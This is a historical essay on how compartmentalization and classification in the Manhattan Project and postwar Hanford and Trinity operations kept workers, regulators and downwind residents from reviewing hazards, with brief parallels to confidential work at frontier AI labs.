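# Compartmentalized Secrecy and Who Gets to Review Technological Hazards: From the Manhattan Project to Frontier AI Labs

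## What is compartmentalization, and who would otherwise review a hazard?

Compartmentalization is the practice of dividing a program's information so that each person receives only what their task requires. Governments use it in weapons programs and intelligence work, and some companies use versions of it to protect research. It limits what any one spy or careless talker can give away. But people who see one part of a program may miss a danger that appears only when several parts come together, and people outside may not know there is anything to ask about.

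The classic case is the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its security rules became a model for later secret programs. The same problem now arises at frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and keep much of their work confidential for commercial and security reasons.

The United States restricts access to government secrets through three barriers. One is classification, a legal restriction on who may see a piece of information. President Franklin Roosevelt issued the first presidential order on classification in March 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, officials may classify information only if they can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected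 to do to national security. The rule for nuclear weapons information is stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, even if no official has looked at it, and it stays secret until the government declassifies it.

A clearance is an official finding, usually after a background investigation, that a person is trustworthy enough to receive secrets. To see a particular secret, they must also have a need-to-know. NIST's *need-to-know*, an entry in the US standards agency's glossary, defines this as a determination that someone requires specific information for an authorized governmental function. Someone else makes that determination, so an engineer may have to make a case for seeing a document, which they can't do if they don't know it exists. A farmer downwind of a plutonium plant performs no governmental function, so they don't meet the definition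 even if they need to know what the plant releases into the air.

### The physicists' own restraint, 1939 to 1940

Scientists began the secrecy around the bomb three years before the Army took over the work. Around the turn of 1939, physicists in Europe discovered fission, in which a uranium nucleus struck by a neutron splits in two and releases energy. If each split also frees neutrons that split further nuclei, a chain reaction follows, and possibly an explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about such a reaction since 1933 and wanted physicists to stop publishing on it. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard took to mean assuming the worst and preparing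 for it.

On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he had proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission did release neutrons. By the end of March, his allies had a fuller plan in which authors would send papers to journals to establish who came first, editors would delay printing, and cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts. Leading American and British physicists agreed, some reluctantly, but Joliot refused. His team doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact, feared losing credit and funding, and had learned of an American news release that seemed to have already revealed the result. In April they published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, which prompted scientists in Britain and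 Germany to alert their governments.

The restraint took hold only in 1940, as France was falling. Journal editors began sending papers they were unsure about publishing to Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who usually circulated them to a small subcommittee and then told the editors whether to print them. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, Smyth stressed that the arrangement was voluntary. Under this arrangement, a handful of physicists checked work that the whole field would ordinarily have read.

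Withholding a result can leave other people's errors uncorrected. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German physicists later made the same measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained enough of. Weart thought that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. According to a later assessment by MIRI, an AI safety research institute, in *New report* (2015), Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but this may not have mattered much because Germany was far behind for other reasons. A secret program that withholds results from its own staff can leave its own errors uncorrected too.

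### Groves's system

The federal agencies that ran the uranium work from June 1940 already required compartmentalization, mainly in research. After General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took command in September 1942, the policy covered almost everything. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes the project's regulations in detail. They allowed people only the classified information their jobs required. Employees worked in small teams and could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. Managers divided plant blueprints so that no reader could infer the whole, and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Most workers did not know exactly what their own plant made. Officials gave those at the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a plausible but misleading explanation.

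Geography reinforced the rules. Oak Ridge enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb, each behind guarded fences. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). In June 1943 Groves and the scientific directors agreed on what information Los Alamos could exchange with the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where physicists worked on reactors. They named the people who could take part and excluded subjects including production reactors, weapons and schedules.

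J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, won an exception to compartmentalization within the laboratory. Scientists with white badges, the highest level, could attend regular talks on the laboratory's progress and unsolved problems. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, describes Oppenheimer's written policy as a middle ground between the full exchange that most scientists wanted and the strict division that Groves demanded.

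Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". His rule was that people should learn only what their own work required. He believed this also made the project more efficient, because it kept people working on their own tasks instead of following their curiosity. He applied the same thinking to the press. In memoir passages reproduced in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), Groves explains that he wanted nothing in print that might draw attention to any phase of the project, because enemy intelligence could assemble fragments. A public safety warning would draw that kind of attention and supply one of those fragments.

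Groves's other concern was speed. He recalled in 1954 that anyone who thought something would delay the bomb by even a day had a duty to bypass all channels and telephone him directly. People could have used this way around the compartments to report a danger, provided that it threatened the schedule and they understood enough to recognize it.

Many scientists thought that the policy caused delay. Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier if the people who knew two related facts had not been in different compartments. He was a determined opponent of the policy, and nobody can test his estimate. James Franck, a physicist who also disliked the system, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be unrelenting, although he thought the system had wasted a great deal of talent and time. Groves's defenders can cite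 the National Counterintelligence Center's judgment that Soviet spying was most successful at Los Alamos, where scientists had talked most freely. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs, one of the spies there, was an authorized participant who had come with the British team, and compartments could only limit what such a person learned, not identify him as a spy.

### Who can catch a hazard

A dangerous program has several kinds of potential reviewer, each able to notice different things. The table shows what each can see and which form of secrecy stops them.

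| Who | What they are placed to notice | What removes them |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Odd readings, leaks and failures at their own station | Need-to-know rules that hide what a material is or why a precaution exists |
| Colleagues in other parts of the program | Dangers that arise where two parts meet | Bans on discussing other teams' work; controls on travel |
| Internal safety staff | Patterns across a site and breaches of its limits | Exclusion from a compartment; pressure from the employer who also sets the schedule |
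| Regulators and legislators | Whether the limits themselves are adequate | Classification, if they lack clearance or a recognized need-to-know; ignorance that the program exists |
| Independent scientists | Mistakes that everyone inside shares | Classification; data that nobody publishes |
| People exposed | Illness, sick animals, and local habits that planners overlook | Secrecy about the existence of the risk |

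Need-to-know rules limit who inside a program can review a hazard, and classification excludes most potential reviewers outside it. The Manhattan Project used both. At Oak Ridge, operators' ignorance contributed to a near-accident with uranium. Congress, which might have asked questions on the public's behalf, knew almost nothing. In 1944 officials briefed seven of its leaders because they needed at least $600 million for the coming year and could no longer hide such a sum. Congress first inspected the project in May 1945, when five members of the House spent two days at Oak Ridge under Groves's guidance. Fear of spies was only part of the reason for this secrecy. Wellerstein notes that project leaders also feared Congress, which could cut the funding or force a public debate, whereas German knowledge of the bomb probably could not have stopped the project.

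Giving a few outsiders access to secret information does not necessarily restore the independent review that secrecy removes. A cleared reviewer has permission to see secret information in order to judge a program's safety, while an independent reviewer does not depend on the program for employment, funding or permission to speak. One person can be both, but often is not. From 1947 to 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) built and tested nuclear weapons and also judged whether that work was safe.

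Reviewers can also be shut out of information that isn't classified. The US Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a federal panel that reported in 1995, pointed out that much unclassified information is beyond a citizen's reach in practice. An agency may have no duty to release it, or may publish it in technical reports too obscure or costly for most people to use.

### The fact, the purpose and the means of a risk

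A good reason to conceal a design is not automatically a reason to conceal a danger, though officials often treat every part of a secret activity as secret. ACHRE distinguished three things they might be hiding: the fact that a risk exists, the purpose behind it, and the means, such as the science or technology involved. In the committee's example of bomb tests, the bomb's design and many of the tests' specific purposes were secret, but in many cases the public was told that something hazardous was about to happen.

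Concealing that a hazard exists most directly harms the people exposed to it, because it takes away their chance to protect themselves. The committee observed that if people downwind are warned, they can stay indoors, change what they eat or leave. During the war, Du Pont, the company that ran Hanford, proposed a practice evacuation. Groves refused, arguing that it would cause a complete breakdown in the project's security. Everyone present would have learned from the drill that they might have to flee Hanford, though they would have learned nothing about the design of the reactors.

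Knowing only that radioactive material has been released can help people protect themselves. Fallout is radioactive material that settles to the ground after a nuclear explosion. Scientists measure radioactivity in curies, and one curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second. Iodine-131, which both bomb tests and plutonium plants released, collects in the thyroid gland and reaches people largely through milk from cows that graze on contaminated pasture. Half of it decays every eight days, so less than a thousandth remains after eighty days. A family that knows of a release can avoid most of the dose by drinking stored or powdered milk for a few weeks, without learning anything about how a bomb works. Strontium-90 lasts longer, with a half-life of about 29 years, and collects in bone because it is chemically similar to calcium.

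Hazard information is what people need to judge or avoid a danger, such as doses, places, times and failures. Proliferation-sensitive information is what would help someone else build or use the technology. The two can overlap, as when Hanford's managers in the 1950s worried that figures on contamination of the Columbia River would let an adversary estimate how much plutonium the plant produced.

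The distinction also applies to AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and an evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Any user may find a fault in a public model, but during internal deployment only employees and invited outsiders can, and the public may not know that the model exists. Government secrecy is also entering the field. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2026, instructed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities.

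### How much another reviewer adds

If n reviewers look for the same flaw and each independently finds it with probability p, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Even mediocre reviewers are therefore valuable in numbers. If p is 0.2, a single reviewer finds the flaw 20% of the time, while a group of ten finds it 89% of the time. A rule that cuts those ten reviewers to three lowers the chance of finding the flaw to 49%.

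The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that reviewers judge independently. In the spring of 1939, Fermi, Niels Bohr and Joliot's group all thought an atomic bomb was unlikely for many years, if it was possible at all. They were among the best nuclear physicists alive and worked in different places, but they all pictured a bomb made of tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating enough of the rare isotope uranium-235. Three more experts who pictured the same bomb would probably have agreed with them.

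Suppose instead that half of all flaws lie behind an assumption that every insider shares, so no insider ever finds them, and that each insider finds any other flaw with probability 0.4. Each insider still finds 20% of flaws overall, but three together have a 39% chance of finding a given flaw, down from 49%, and ten have a 50% chance, down from 89%. Adding an eleventh insider raises that chance by about a tenth of a percentage point, while adding an outsider who does not share the assumption, and who finds any flaw with probability 0.2, raises it by ten points.

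Separation can sometimes help. In 1941 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and a group in Britain each assessed whether an atomic bomb was feasible. The American committee did not see the British review, so Smyth counted the two as independent evaluations. This was useful because Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the American research, could read both.

The same arithmetic supports Groves. If each person who holds a secret independently leaks it with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten people and 63% with a hundred. The harm from a leak depends on the secret, and a hundred people who know where fallout will land have far less to give an enemy than ten who know how to build the bomb.

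## Did need-to-know rules hide dangers from the people doing the work?

Operators can catch a fault early only if they know what a dangerous condition looks like, and many Manhattan Project workers did not. At Oak Ridge in 1944, staff preparing to purify uranium for the bomb did not know that their solutions could start a chain reaction. The Army officers who limited what the staff could know did not know this either.

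### Uranium in water

A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of uranium, called the critical mass, because too many neutrons escape from a smaller piece. Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow ones are much better at splitting uranium-235. The hydrogen in water slows neutrons down, so uranium dissolved in water can reach a chain reaction with far less material than a bomb needs. The burst of radiation can kill people nearby, even though there is no nuclear explosion like a bomb's.

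Richard Feynman, then a young theoretical physicist at Los Alamos, later described in *Los Alamos From Below* how the danger came to light. By his account, chemists at Oak Ridge were practicing the purification process while they still had only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, which has an increased share of uranium-235. They also had to measure the uranium-235 in their samples, and kept getting it wrong despite instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, wanted to go and watch them work. The Army refused because its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place, but Segrè insisted and finally went.

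As he walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they said they would. When he asked whether it would explode, they were astonished. According to Feynman, Army officers took the staff's alarm as proof that nobody should have told them anything.

The officers thought the plant was safe because they knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required, which Feynman put at about 20 kilograms, and knew that the plant would never hold that much. But they did not know about the effect of water, so they could not see that the chemists needed to know about it. Soviet officials, by contrast, later kept known design faults from reactor operators.

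Others in the project understood the physics well. Los Alamos was planning a small reactor, the Water Boiler, that would run on enriched uranium dissolved in water. Robert Christy, a physicist there, made the first calculation of how much uranium it would need, according to *Feynman's War* (Galison, 1998). Oak Ridge had its own experimental reactor a few miles from the plant where the chemists worked, and it had been running on slowed neutrons since November 1943.

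After Segrè's discovery, Oppenheimer telegraphed him to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, at Los Alamos, Christy's group calculated how much uranium in solution could safely collect in one place, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Feynman took both sets of results to Oak Ridge, where he found that the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large number of boxes in one room, but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so the two stores had to be treated as one.

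Before the safety meeting, a colonel sent word that Feynman should tell the staff what to do but not how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that people could not obey rules unless they understood them. He added that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety, a statement Oppenheimer had given him to use if necessary. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed.

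Feynman's argument was good because a list of rules covers only the dangers its writer foresaw. A worker who knows that water slows neutrons can work out why a flood would be dangerous, but one who knows only to keep certain boxes apart has no reason to worry about it. Hanford's managers banned Boraxo soap because it contained boron, which absorbs neutrons and could have stopped the reactor from working if it got into the graphite. A worker who did not know the reason for the ban could not tell which other products to keep away from the reactor.

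### What the wartime records confirm

Feynman published his memoir in 1976, more than thirty years after the events, and he liked a good story. In *Feynman and the Bomb*, Wellerstein (2014) cautions that Feynman usually cast himself as either a lucky average man or the one brilliant mind in the room. Wellerstein still reads the Oak Ridge story as being about ignorance that secrecy had produced throughout the system.

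The surviving documents confirm much of Feynman's account. Galison found that Christy fell ill in April 1944 and that Feynman went in his place, inspected the plant and spent the night of April 24 writing a report. The next day he presented it to a group that included Colonel K. D. Nichols and a Lieutenant Zumwalt, whom the memoir names as Feynman's escort. Feynman told them that they could store any quantity of natural uranium safely. For uranium containing 5% uranium-235, the limit in water was 30 pounds. At 50%, it was only 350 grams unless they added cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. He also warned about floods, fires and boxes stacked too closely.

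*Manhattan District History*, the official history of Los Alamos (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), gives an early estimate of 15 kilograms for the critical mass of uranium-235 in a bomb. The 350-gram limit is about a fortieth of that, but it included a safety margin, so the true reduction was smaller. Feynman therefore probably exaggerated when he recalled that water cut the amount to less than a hundredth. His remark that the plant would have blown up was probably an exaggeration too.

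Galison's account of the Oak Ridge work does not mention Segrè's visit, the Army's first refusal or the argument over explaining the rules. These details, which bear most directly on need-to-know, rest on Feynman's memory. The case is therefore stronger evidence of a serious danger than of how officers reacted to it.

The records do support his claim that Oak Ridge's staff began making their own calculations. In one of his reports, Feynman gave the engineers a simple test for whether a system would sustain a chain reaction:

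2.15 × U × F = 1

Here U is the fraction of fast neutrons that slow down, F is the fraction of slow neutrons that cause a fission, and 2.15 is the average number of new fast neutrons each fission produces. If 70% of neutrons slow down, the reaction sustains itself once about 66% of those cause a fission. If cadmium lowers that share to 50%, each generation of neutrons is about three-quarters the size of the last, and the reaction dies out.

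In November 1944 Lieutenant Colonel John Ruhoff used Feynman's preliminary figures for a group of storage tanks to make his own estimates, and suggested coating the tanks with cadmium. Feynman checked and found the coating unnecessary, because the design was safe as long as a tank's surroundings sent back less than 80% of the neutrons that left it. He deliberately estimated high, and found that the other tanks would return at most 20% and the floor and ceiling about 40%. Ruhoff's mistake was on the safe side, and he could not have made his estimates if Feynman had given Oak Ridge only a list of instructions.

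### Philadelphia and Hanford

Soldiers sent to the Philadelphia Navy Yard knew that their work was dangerous but little else about it. The Navy was testing thermal diffusion there, a method that partly separates the forms of uranium by holding a liquid compound, uranium hexafluoride, between a hot surface and a cold one. According to *Little known heroes of the nuclear age* (2013), a history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, the Army gathered ten soldiers in late August 1944 and asked them to volunteer. Officers told them that the job was very dangerous, involved a new and untried process, and would help win the war. All ten stayed in the room, although they were free to leave.

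On September 2, two civilian engineers, Peter Bragg and Douglas Meigs, were trying to clear a blocked tube. One of the volunteers, Private Arnold Kramish, was with them. A cylinder of uranium hexafluoride exploded and broke nearby steam pipes. The compound reacted with the steam to form hydrofluoric acid, and the men were caught in a scalding, acidic and radioactive cloud. Bragg and Meigs died. The acid damaged Kramish's corneas, and his sight did not return for a week. The accident critically injured two soldiers just outside the room, one of whom, Private John Hoffman, dragged the victims out. The cloud spread over much of the Navy Yard, including a battleship 200 yards away, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Peter Newport Bragg, Jr*.

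The Army gave Hoffman a medal for heroism, but the project's secrecy kept him from telling anyone about the citation until 1946. Bragg was 24. For nearly fifty years, his mother kept his belongings and newspaper clippings in what she called her "grief box." Kramish and Bragg's brother campaigned for the Navy to honor Bragg, and it did so in June 1993, after both of Bragg's parents had died.

It is unclear what officials told the doctors, or what they told the families about the cause of the deaths. The doctors would have needed to know that the burns involved hydrofluoric acid, which keeps penetrating tissue and binds calcium in the body, so its burns require different treatment from a scald.

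The explosion itself is weaker evidence against need-to-know rules than the Oak Ridge case. Bragg and Meigs were chemical engineers who worked directly with the material, and there is no sign that they lacked information that would have saved them. Secrecy mattered more for the soldiers, who agreed to face a danger that nobody had described to them, and for others in the yard, who had no reason to expect a cloud of uranium. There was also little time to learn from the accident, because Oak Ridge's own thermal diffusion plant began operating two weeks later, on the last day of the 90-day deadline Groves had given its builders.

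At Hanford, by contrast, managers foresaw an emergency and wanted to prepare for it. According to ACHRE, the practice evacuation that Groves refused on security grounds would have involved the Hanford camp, a temporary town that housed tens of thousands of construction workers. Officials usually explained radioactivity to Hanford's workers only by comparing it vaguely to X-rays.

A drill would have shown whether there were enough vehicles, whether the roads could handle them and whether people knew where to go. Groves might have learned some of this while revealing less by calling the drill practice for a chemical leak, since officials already gave Oak Ridge workers a misleading account of their plant. No wartime accident forced the camp to evacuate, so nobody found out how much harm the lack of practice would have done.

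### Whether explanation improves the work

Feynman believed that secrecy also made people worse at their jobs. Los Alamos used IBM punched-card machines to calculate what would happen inside an exploding bomb. The Army assigned young soldiers with engineering ability to run them, but didn't tell them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman took over the group, Oppenheimer got special permission from security officers to let Feynman explain the work to the soldiers. The group then finished nine problems in three months, an improvement Feynman attributed entirely to the explanation.

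That would be a ninefold increase, from one problem every three months to three a month, but other things changed too. Feynman replaced Stanley Frankel, who had designed the system but became so absorbed in experimenting with the machines that he stopped supervising. The soldiers started working at night and began running two or three problems at once on cards of different colors, which raised the group's output without making any single problem faster. If running problems in parallel alone doubled or tripled output, the other changes together account for a factor of 3 to 4.5. Galison puts more weight on how Feynman reorganized the calculation into standard steps. The total is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the memoir a colleague credits the group with nearly two problems a month, which would make the increase less than sixfold.

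The explanation may have caused some of these changes. Feynman remembered that once the soldiers knew what the work was for, they worked nights without supervision and invented several of the group's methods. In a rush before the first bomb test, they noticed that a mistake on one card affected only nearby cards in the next cycle and then spread gradually. Instead of starting again, they recalculated about ten cards around the mistake while the full deck of fifty kept going, then put the corrected cards back. Someone who understands what a calculation represents is more likely to think of this than someone who only knows which cards to feed into which machine. The example shows the soldiers correcting errors in a way their supervisor had not taught them, though it doesn't prove that secrecy had caused the earlier slowness.

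### A working system or a lucky visit

The soldiers at the machines knew so little even though they worked at the most open site in the project. Hawkins and colleagues explain why Los Alamos was an exception. Many of its scientists had worked on other war research and strongly opposed compartmentalization. They also faced unforeseeable problems, so nobody could say in advance who would need which information. The Army accepted free discussion inside the laboratory in return for stricter isolation from the outside, and made Oppenheimer responsible for security policy there. In April 1943, the physicist Robert Serber told new staff in introductory lectures that slow neutrons split uranium-235 more effectively than fast ones, a fact that Oak Ridge's chemists learned a year later.

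The laboratory's regular colloquia, open to scientists with white badges, kept this exchange going. They are part of the case for Groves's system because they show that it allowed exceptions where people needed to share ideas. The system also allowed the danger at Oak Ridge to be corrected without public disclosure. The staff had to learn how neutrons behave, but they did not need to know the bomb's design. Once Los Alamos understood the problem, it responded quickly, and the colonel changed his mind in five minutes.

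However, Segrè discovered the problem only because of a visit that the Army had tried to prevent. He went to Oak Ridge to correct faulty measurements, not to inspect the plant's safety, and happened to see a bottle of uranium solution go past. The rules did not provide for someone who understood chain reactions to check the chemists' plans. Someone else might have caught the mistake in time, since Oak Ridge still had very little enriched uranium, but the danger would have grown as the plant produced more. The colloquia could not have revealed it either, unless someone at Los Alamos knew how Oak Ridge handled its solutions.

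Feynman went on advising Oak Ridge until September 1945, alongside his work on the bomb. Late that year the physicist Dixon Callihan set up a research group there to study how much uranium the plants could safely hold, according to Y-12's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*. This made the work a continuing responsibility, but the danger remained. In June 1958, enriched uranium solution accidentally collected in a 55-gallon drum at Y-12 and started a chain reaction. Y-12's *Remembering the 1958 Nuclear Criticality Accident* includes a later safety engineer's lessons from the accident, which were to keep large containers away from such solutions and to investigate minor incidents before they become major ones.

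## What were people near American plants and test sites told?

Workers at Oak Ridge at least knew they had taken a secret war job, but the ranchers of central New Mexico knew of nothing unusual until 5:30 on the morning of July 16, 1945. The Manhattan Project then exploded the first atomic bomb in a test code-named Trinity. The nearest home was about twenty miles away. Officials had a plan to evacuate the area but had not told the people who lived there.

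### Trinity

Before the test, Los Alamos scientists John Magee and Joseph Hirschfelder warned that radioactive dust might force nearby towns to evacuate. They estimated that someone there could receive about 22 roentgens of radiation in the hours after the explosion; the safety standard at the time was 0.1 roentgen a day. Hirschfelder later recalled that very few people believed them, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

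James Nolan, a doctor at Los Alamos, took a monitoring and evacuation plan for the Trinity test to Groves, who asked whether he was "a Hearst propagandist", a reference to the newspaper owner. Groves approved the plan only after Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, intervened. Groves feared both lawsuits and publicity, and Army intelligence agents mapped where everyone within forty miles lived, according to the Department of Energy's *Safety and the Trinity Test*.

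Six days before the test, Oppenheimer agreed that evacuation would begin only at a total of 60 to 100 roentgens, which is 600 to 1,000 times the daily limit. People start to fall ill at roughly the upper end of that range. Monitors would measure radiation from outside the body, not from dust that people breathed in or swallowed. On the day of the test, 144 soldiers waited near the village of Bingham with 140 vehicles and two days of supplies for 450 people.

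The Army also had a cover story, for which the journalist William Laurence had drafted press releases two months before the Trinity test (*Trinity test press releases (May 1945)*). The local air base's announcement, reproduced in Trinity Remembered's *Official Statement*, said that a remote ammunition magazine had exploded. It added that weather affecting some gas shells might make it desirable to move a few civilians from their homes. The Associated Press repeated this account in *Munitions Explode at Alamo Dump*, along with reports that people had seen the flash 235 miles away.

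The Army could use the story about gas shells to warn people without mentioning an atomic bomb. Officials reserved it for an evacuation, which they never ordered, but they could also have used it to tell families downwind to stay indoors for a few days and cover their drinking water.

Arthur Breslow, one of the monitors, had forgotten his respirator, so he drove through clouds of dust using a slice of bread as a filter. When he reached a working radio, he heard that an evacuation might be imminent, but the readings then fell. Five days later, Warren told Groves that the dust had been a potentially serious hazard over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. In a private letter to Nolan, he wrote more bluntly that a steady wind would have caused "a high mortality".

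The Army's map had missed several ranch families, including the Ratliffs, a couple and their grandson who lived near a canyon with some of the highest radiation readings. Louis Hempelmann, who directed health work at Los Alamos, calculated that they received 47 roentgens over two weeks, when the limit for that period was 1.4. Rain on the night after the test had carried some fallout into their drinking water. Hempelmann and his colleagues visited several times, took water samples and found the family in excellent health, but apparently never mentioned any risk. In November, Mr. Ratliff told them that the ground and fence posts had looked frosted for days after the explosion.

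By then the United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan and publicly announced the New Mexico test, so the need to hide the bomb could not explain why the doctors didn't tell the family what their visits were for. Hempelmann later said that a few people were probably overexposed but nobody could prove it, "so we just assumed we got away with it."

### Iodine from Hanford

Unlike a bomb test, Hanford's releases produced no flash to alert the neighbors. The plant's chemists dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract plutonium, which sent iodine-131 up the stacks as an invisible gas. From 1944 to 1947, Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of it, according to ACHRE.

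The plant's own safety staff recognized the problem early. They timed releases for favorable weather, let fuel cool longer so that more of the iodine decayed, and from 1948 used scrubbers to clean the exhaust. By 1949 daily emissions had fallen to about a thousandth of their wartime peak. When the AEC took over in 1947, it also reviewed Hanford's safety practices, and its advisory panel concluded that the wartime level of risk was no longer justified. People with access to the program's secrets could therefore reduce a hazard without public scrutiny.

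But secrecy made it hard for the staff to learn what happened to the iodine outside the site. They had sampled air, soil, water and plants for several years, but testing farm animals might reveal the releases to the farmers. In 1946 two security agents took Karl Herde, a Hanford biologist, around farms near the Yakima River and introduced him as Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture. He pretended to be trying out an instrument that could judge an animal's "health and vigor" from outside its body. The farmers all cooperated, and while the agents distracted each owner, Herde held the probe over the animal's thyroid.

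The trick produced readings, but it was a poor way to study a hazard. Herde had instructions to answer questions as briefly and vaguely as possible, which made it hard for him to ask farmers where their animals grazed or who drank the milk. Farmers who did not know what he was measuring had no reason to volunteer that information.

In October 1949 the AEC decided to publish a pamphlet on how its plants handled radioactive waste. The Defense Department had objected that describing Hanford's methods could help the Soviet Union hide its own plants. The published version contained no specific numbers. Eight weeks later, Hanford deliberately made what was almost certainly its largest one-day release of iodine.

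The Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the gases they gave off. It had already flown instruments near Hanford, but the plant's emission controls worked so well that the aircraft detected nothing beyond two miles. The Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which then ran Hanford, agreed to release more gas. On December 3, 1949, operators dissolved "green" fuel, which had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, and left the scrubbers off.

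Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so a quarter of it remains after 16 days and about one part in 2,400 after 90. The green fuel therefore contained about 600 times as much iodine as it would have after normal cooling. Scrubbers usually removed about 90% of the iodine, so leaving them off raised the potential release per batch to about 6,000 times the normal amount.

About 8,000 curies escaped, roughly twice what the planners had predicted, according to the General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993). The planners had wanted weather that would dilute the plume before it reached the ground, but the plume hung over the area for several days. Some vegetation had 400 times the radioactivity that Hanford's guidelines allowed permanently. Jack Healy, a Hanford safety scientist, recalled deciding to go ahead despite the weather and feeling no pressure from the Air Force.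 But another official told the General Accounting Office that the AEC had not wanted to proceed and that the Air Force had overruled it.

Nobody warned the public about the "Green Run." ACHRE concluded that the health risk appeared in retrospect to have been negligible. It estimated 0.04 fatal cancers among 30,000 exposed people, or about one chance in 25 of a single death. Hanford's routine releases from 1945 to 1947 were far more dangerous, with an estimated 1.6 thyroid cancer cases among only 3,200 people.

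The risk was low in large part because dairy cows were not grazing on contaminated pasture in December, as Mark Goodman, who researched the Green Run for ACHRE, pointed out. The planners could not have chosen the month for that reason, because scientists did not yet know that people took in iodine mainly through milk. Herbert Parker, a manager at Hanford, wrote afterwards that the risk had been negligible but that his safety staff would resist a repeat. Healy believed that Parker would have objected strongly if he had known about milk.

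In a public notice in 1949, officials could have told families to stay indoors while the plume was overhead, but not to avoid fresh milk, because nobody yet knew it was a hazard. A notice would also have revealed part of an intelligence method, and ACHRE accepted that the purpose of the Green Run was a legitimate secret. It is harder to judge whether officials could have announced a release without explaining it, since Soviet analysts might have guessed why a plant would switch off its own filters.

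The Green Run seems to have produced little intelligence. A 1952 AEC report on detecting foreign atomic work mentions it only in a list of times staff had used a particular instrument. The report relies on Hanford's routine surveys for ways to find plutonium plants.

The Green Run became public in February 1986, when the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages on Hanford's early operations in response to requests from activists. Reporters and residents found the name in the documents, as ACHRE recounts. The government declassified most of the test report in 1989 but acknowledged the intelligence purpose only in 1993. By then many residents no longer believed official statements about risk. Tom Bailie, who had grown up on a farm near Hanford, told ACHRE about a "death mile" where every family had thyroid problems, cancer or handicapped children. ACHRE doubted that even a well-conducted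 federally funded study could now convince people like him. A finding that Hanford had not caused some of these illnesses would not comfort him.

Los Alamos withheld information from its neighbors for longer. Between 1944 and 1961 its scientists blew up 244 test assemblies containing radioactive lanthanum in a canyon about three miles from the town, to check how evenly explosives compressed a bomb's core. From 1949 they fired only when the wind blew away from the town and laboratory, which often meant toward Pueblo Indian and Spanish-speaking communities. Those communities were probably exposed more often than the town, though at lower levels. The laboratory's newsletter mentioned the program in 1963, but the laboratory, by its own account, made no concerted effort to tell the Pueblo people until 1994.

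### Warnings for film makers

Fallout from the Trinity test showed up on Kodak's film. Kodak knew that recycled cardboard could contain traces of radium, which fogs film, so it bought packaging from an Indiana mill that used carefully selected materials. In the autumn of 1945, spots still appeared on X-ray film packed in the mill's board.

Julian Webb, a Kodak physicist, examined the contaminated board. It gave off beta radiation but no alpha radiation, which ruled out radium and other natural sources. The radioactivity halved about every 30 days, so the source had to be recent, and the energy of the radiation matched cerium-141, a fission product. Webb concluded that wind had probably carried the material from New Mexico and that it had entered the mill in river water. In 1947, a consultant at Los Alamos wrote to him asking for details. According to ORAU's *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity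 Test (1945)*, Webb recognized that the finding was sensitive and waited until 1949 to publish it.

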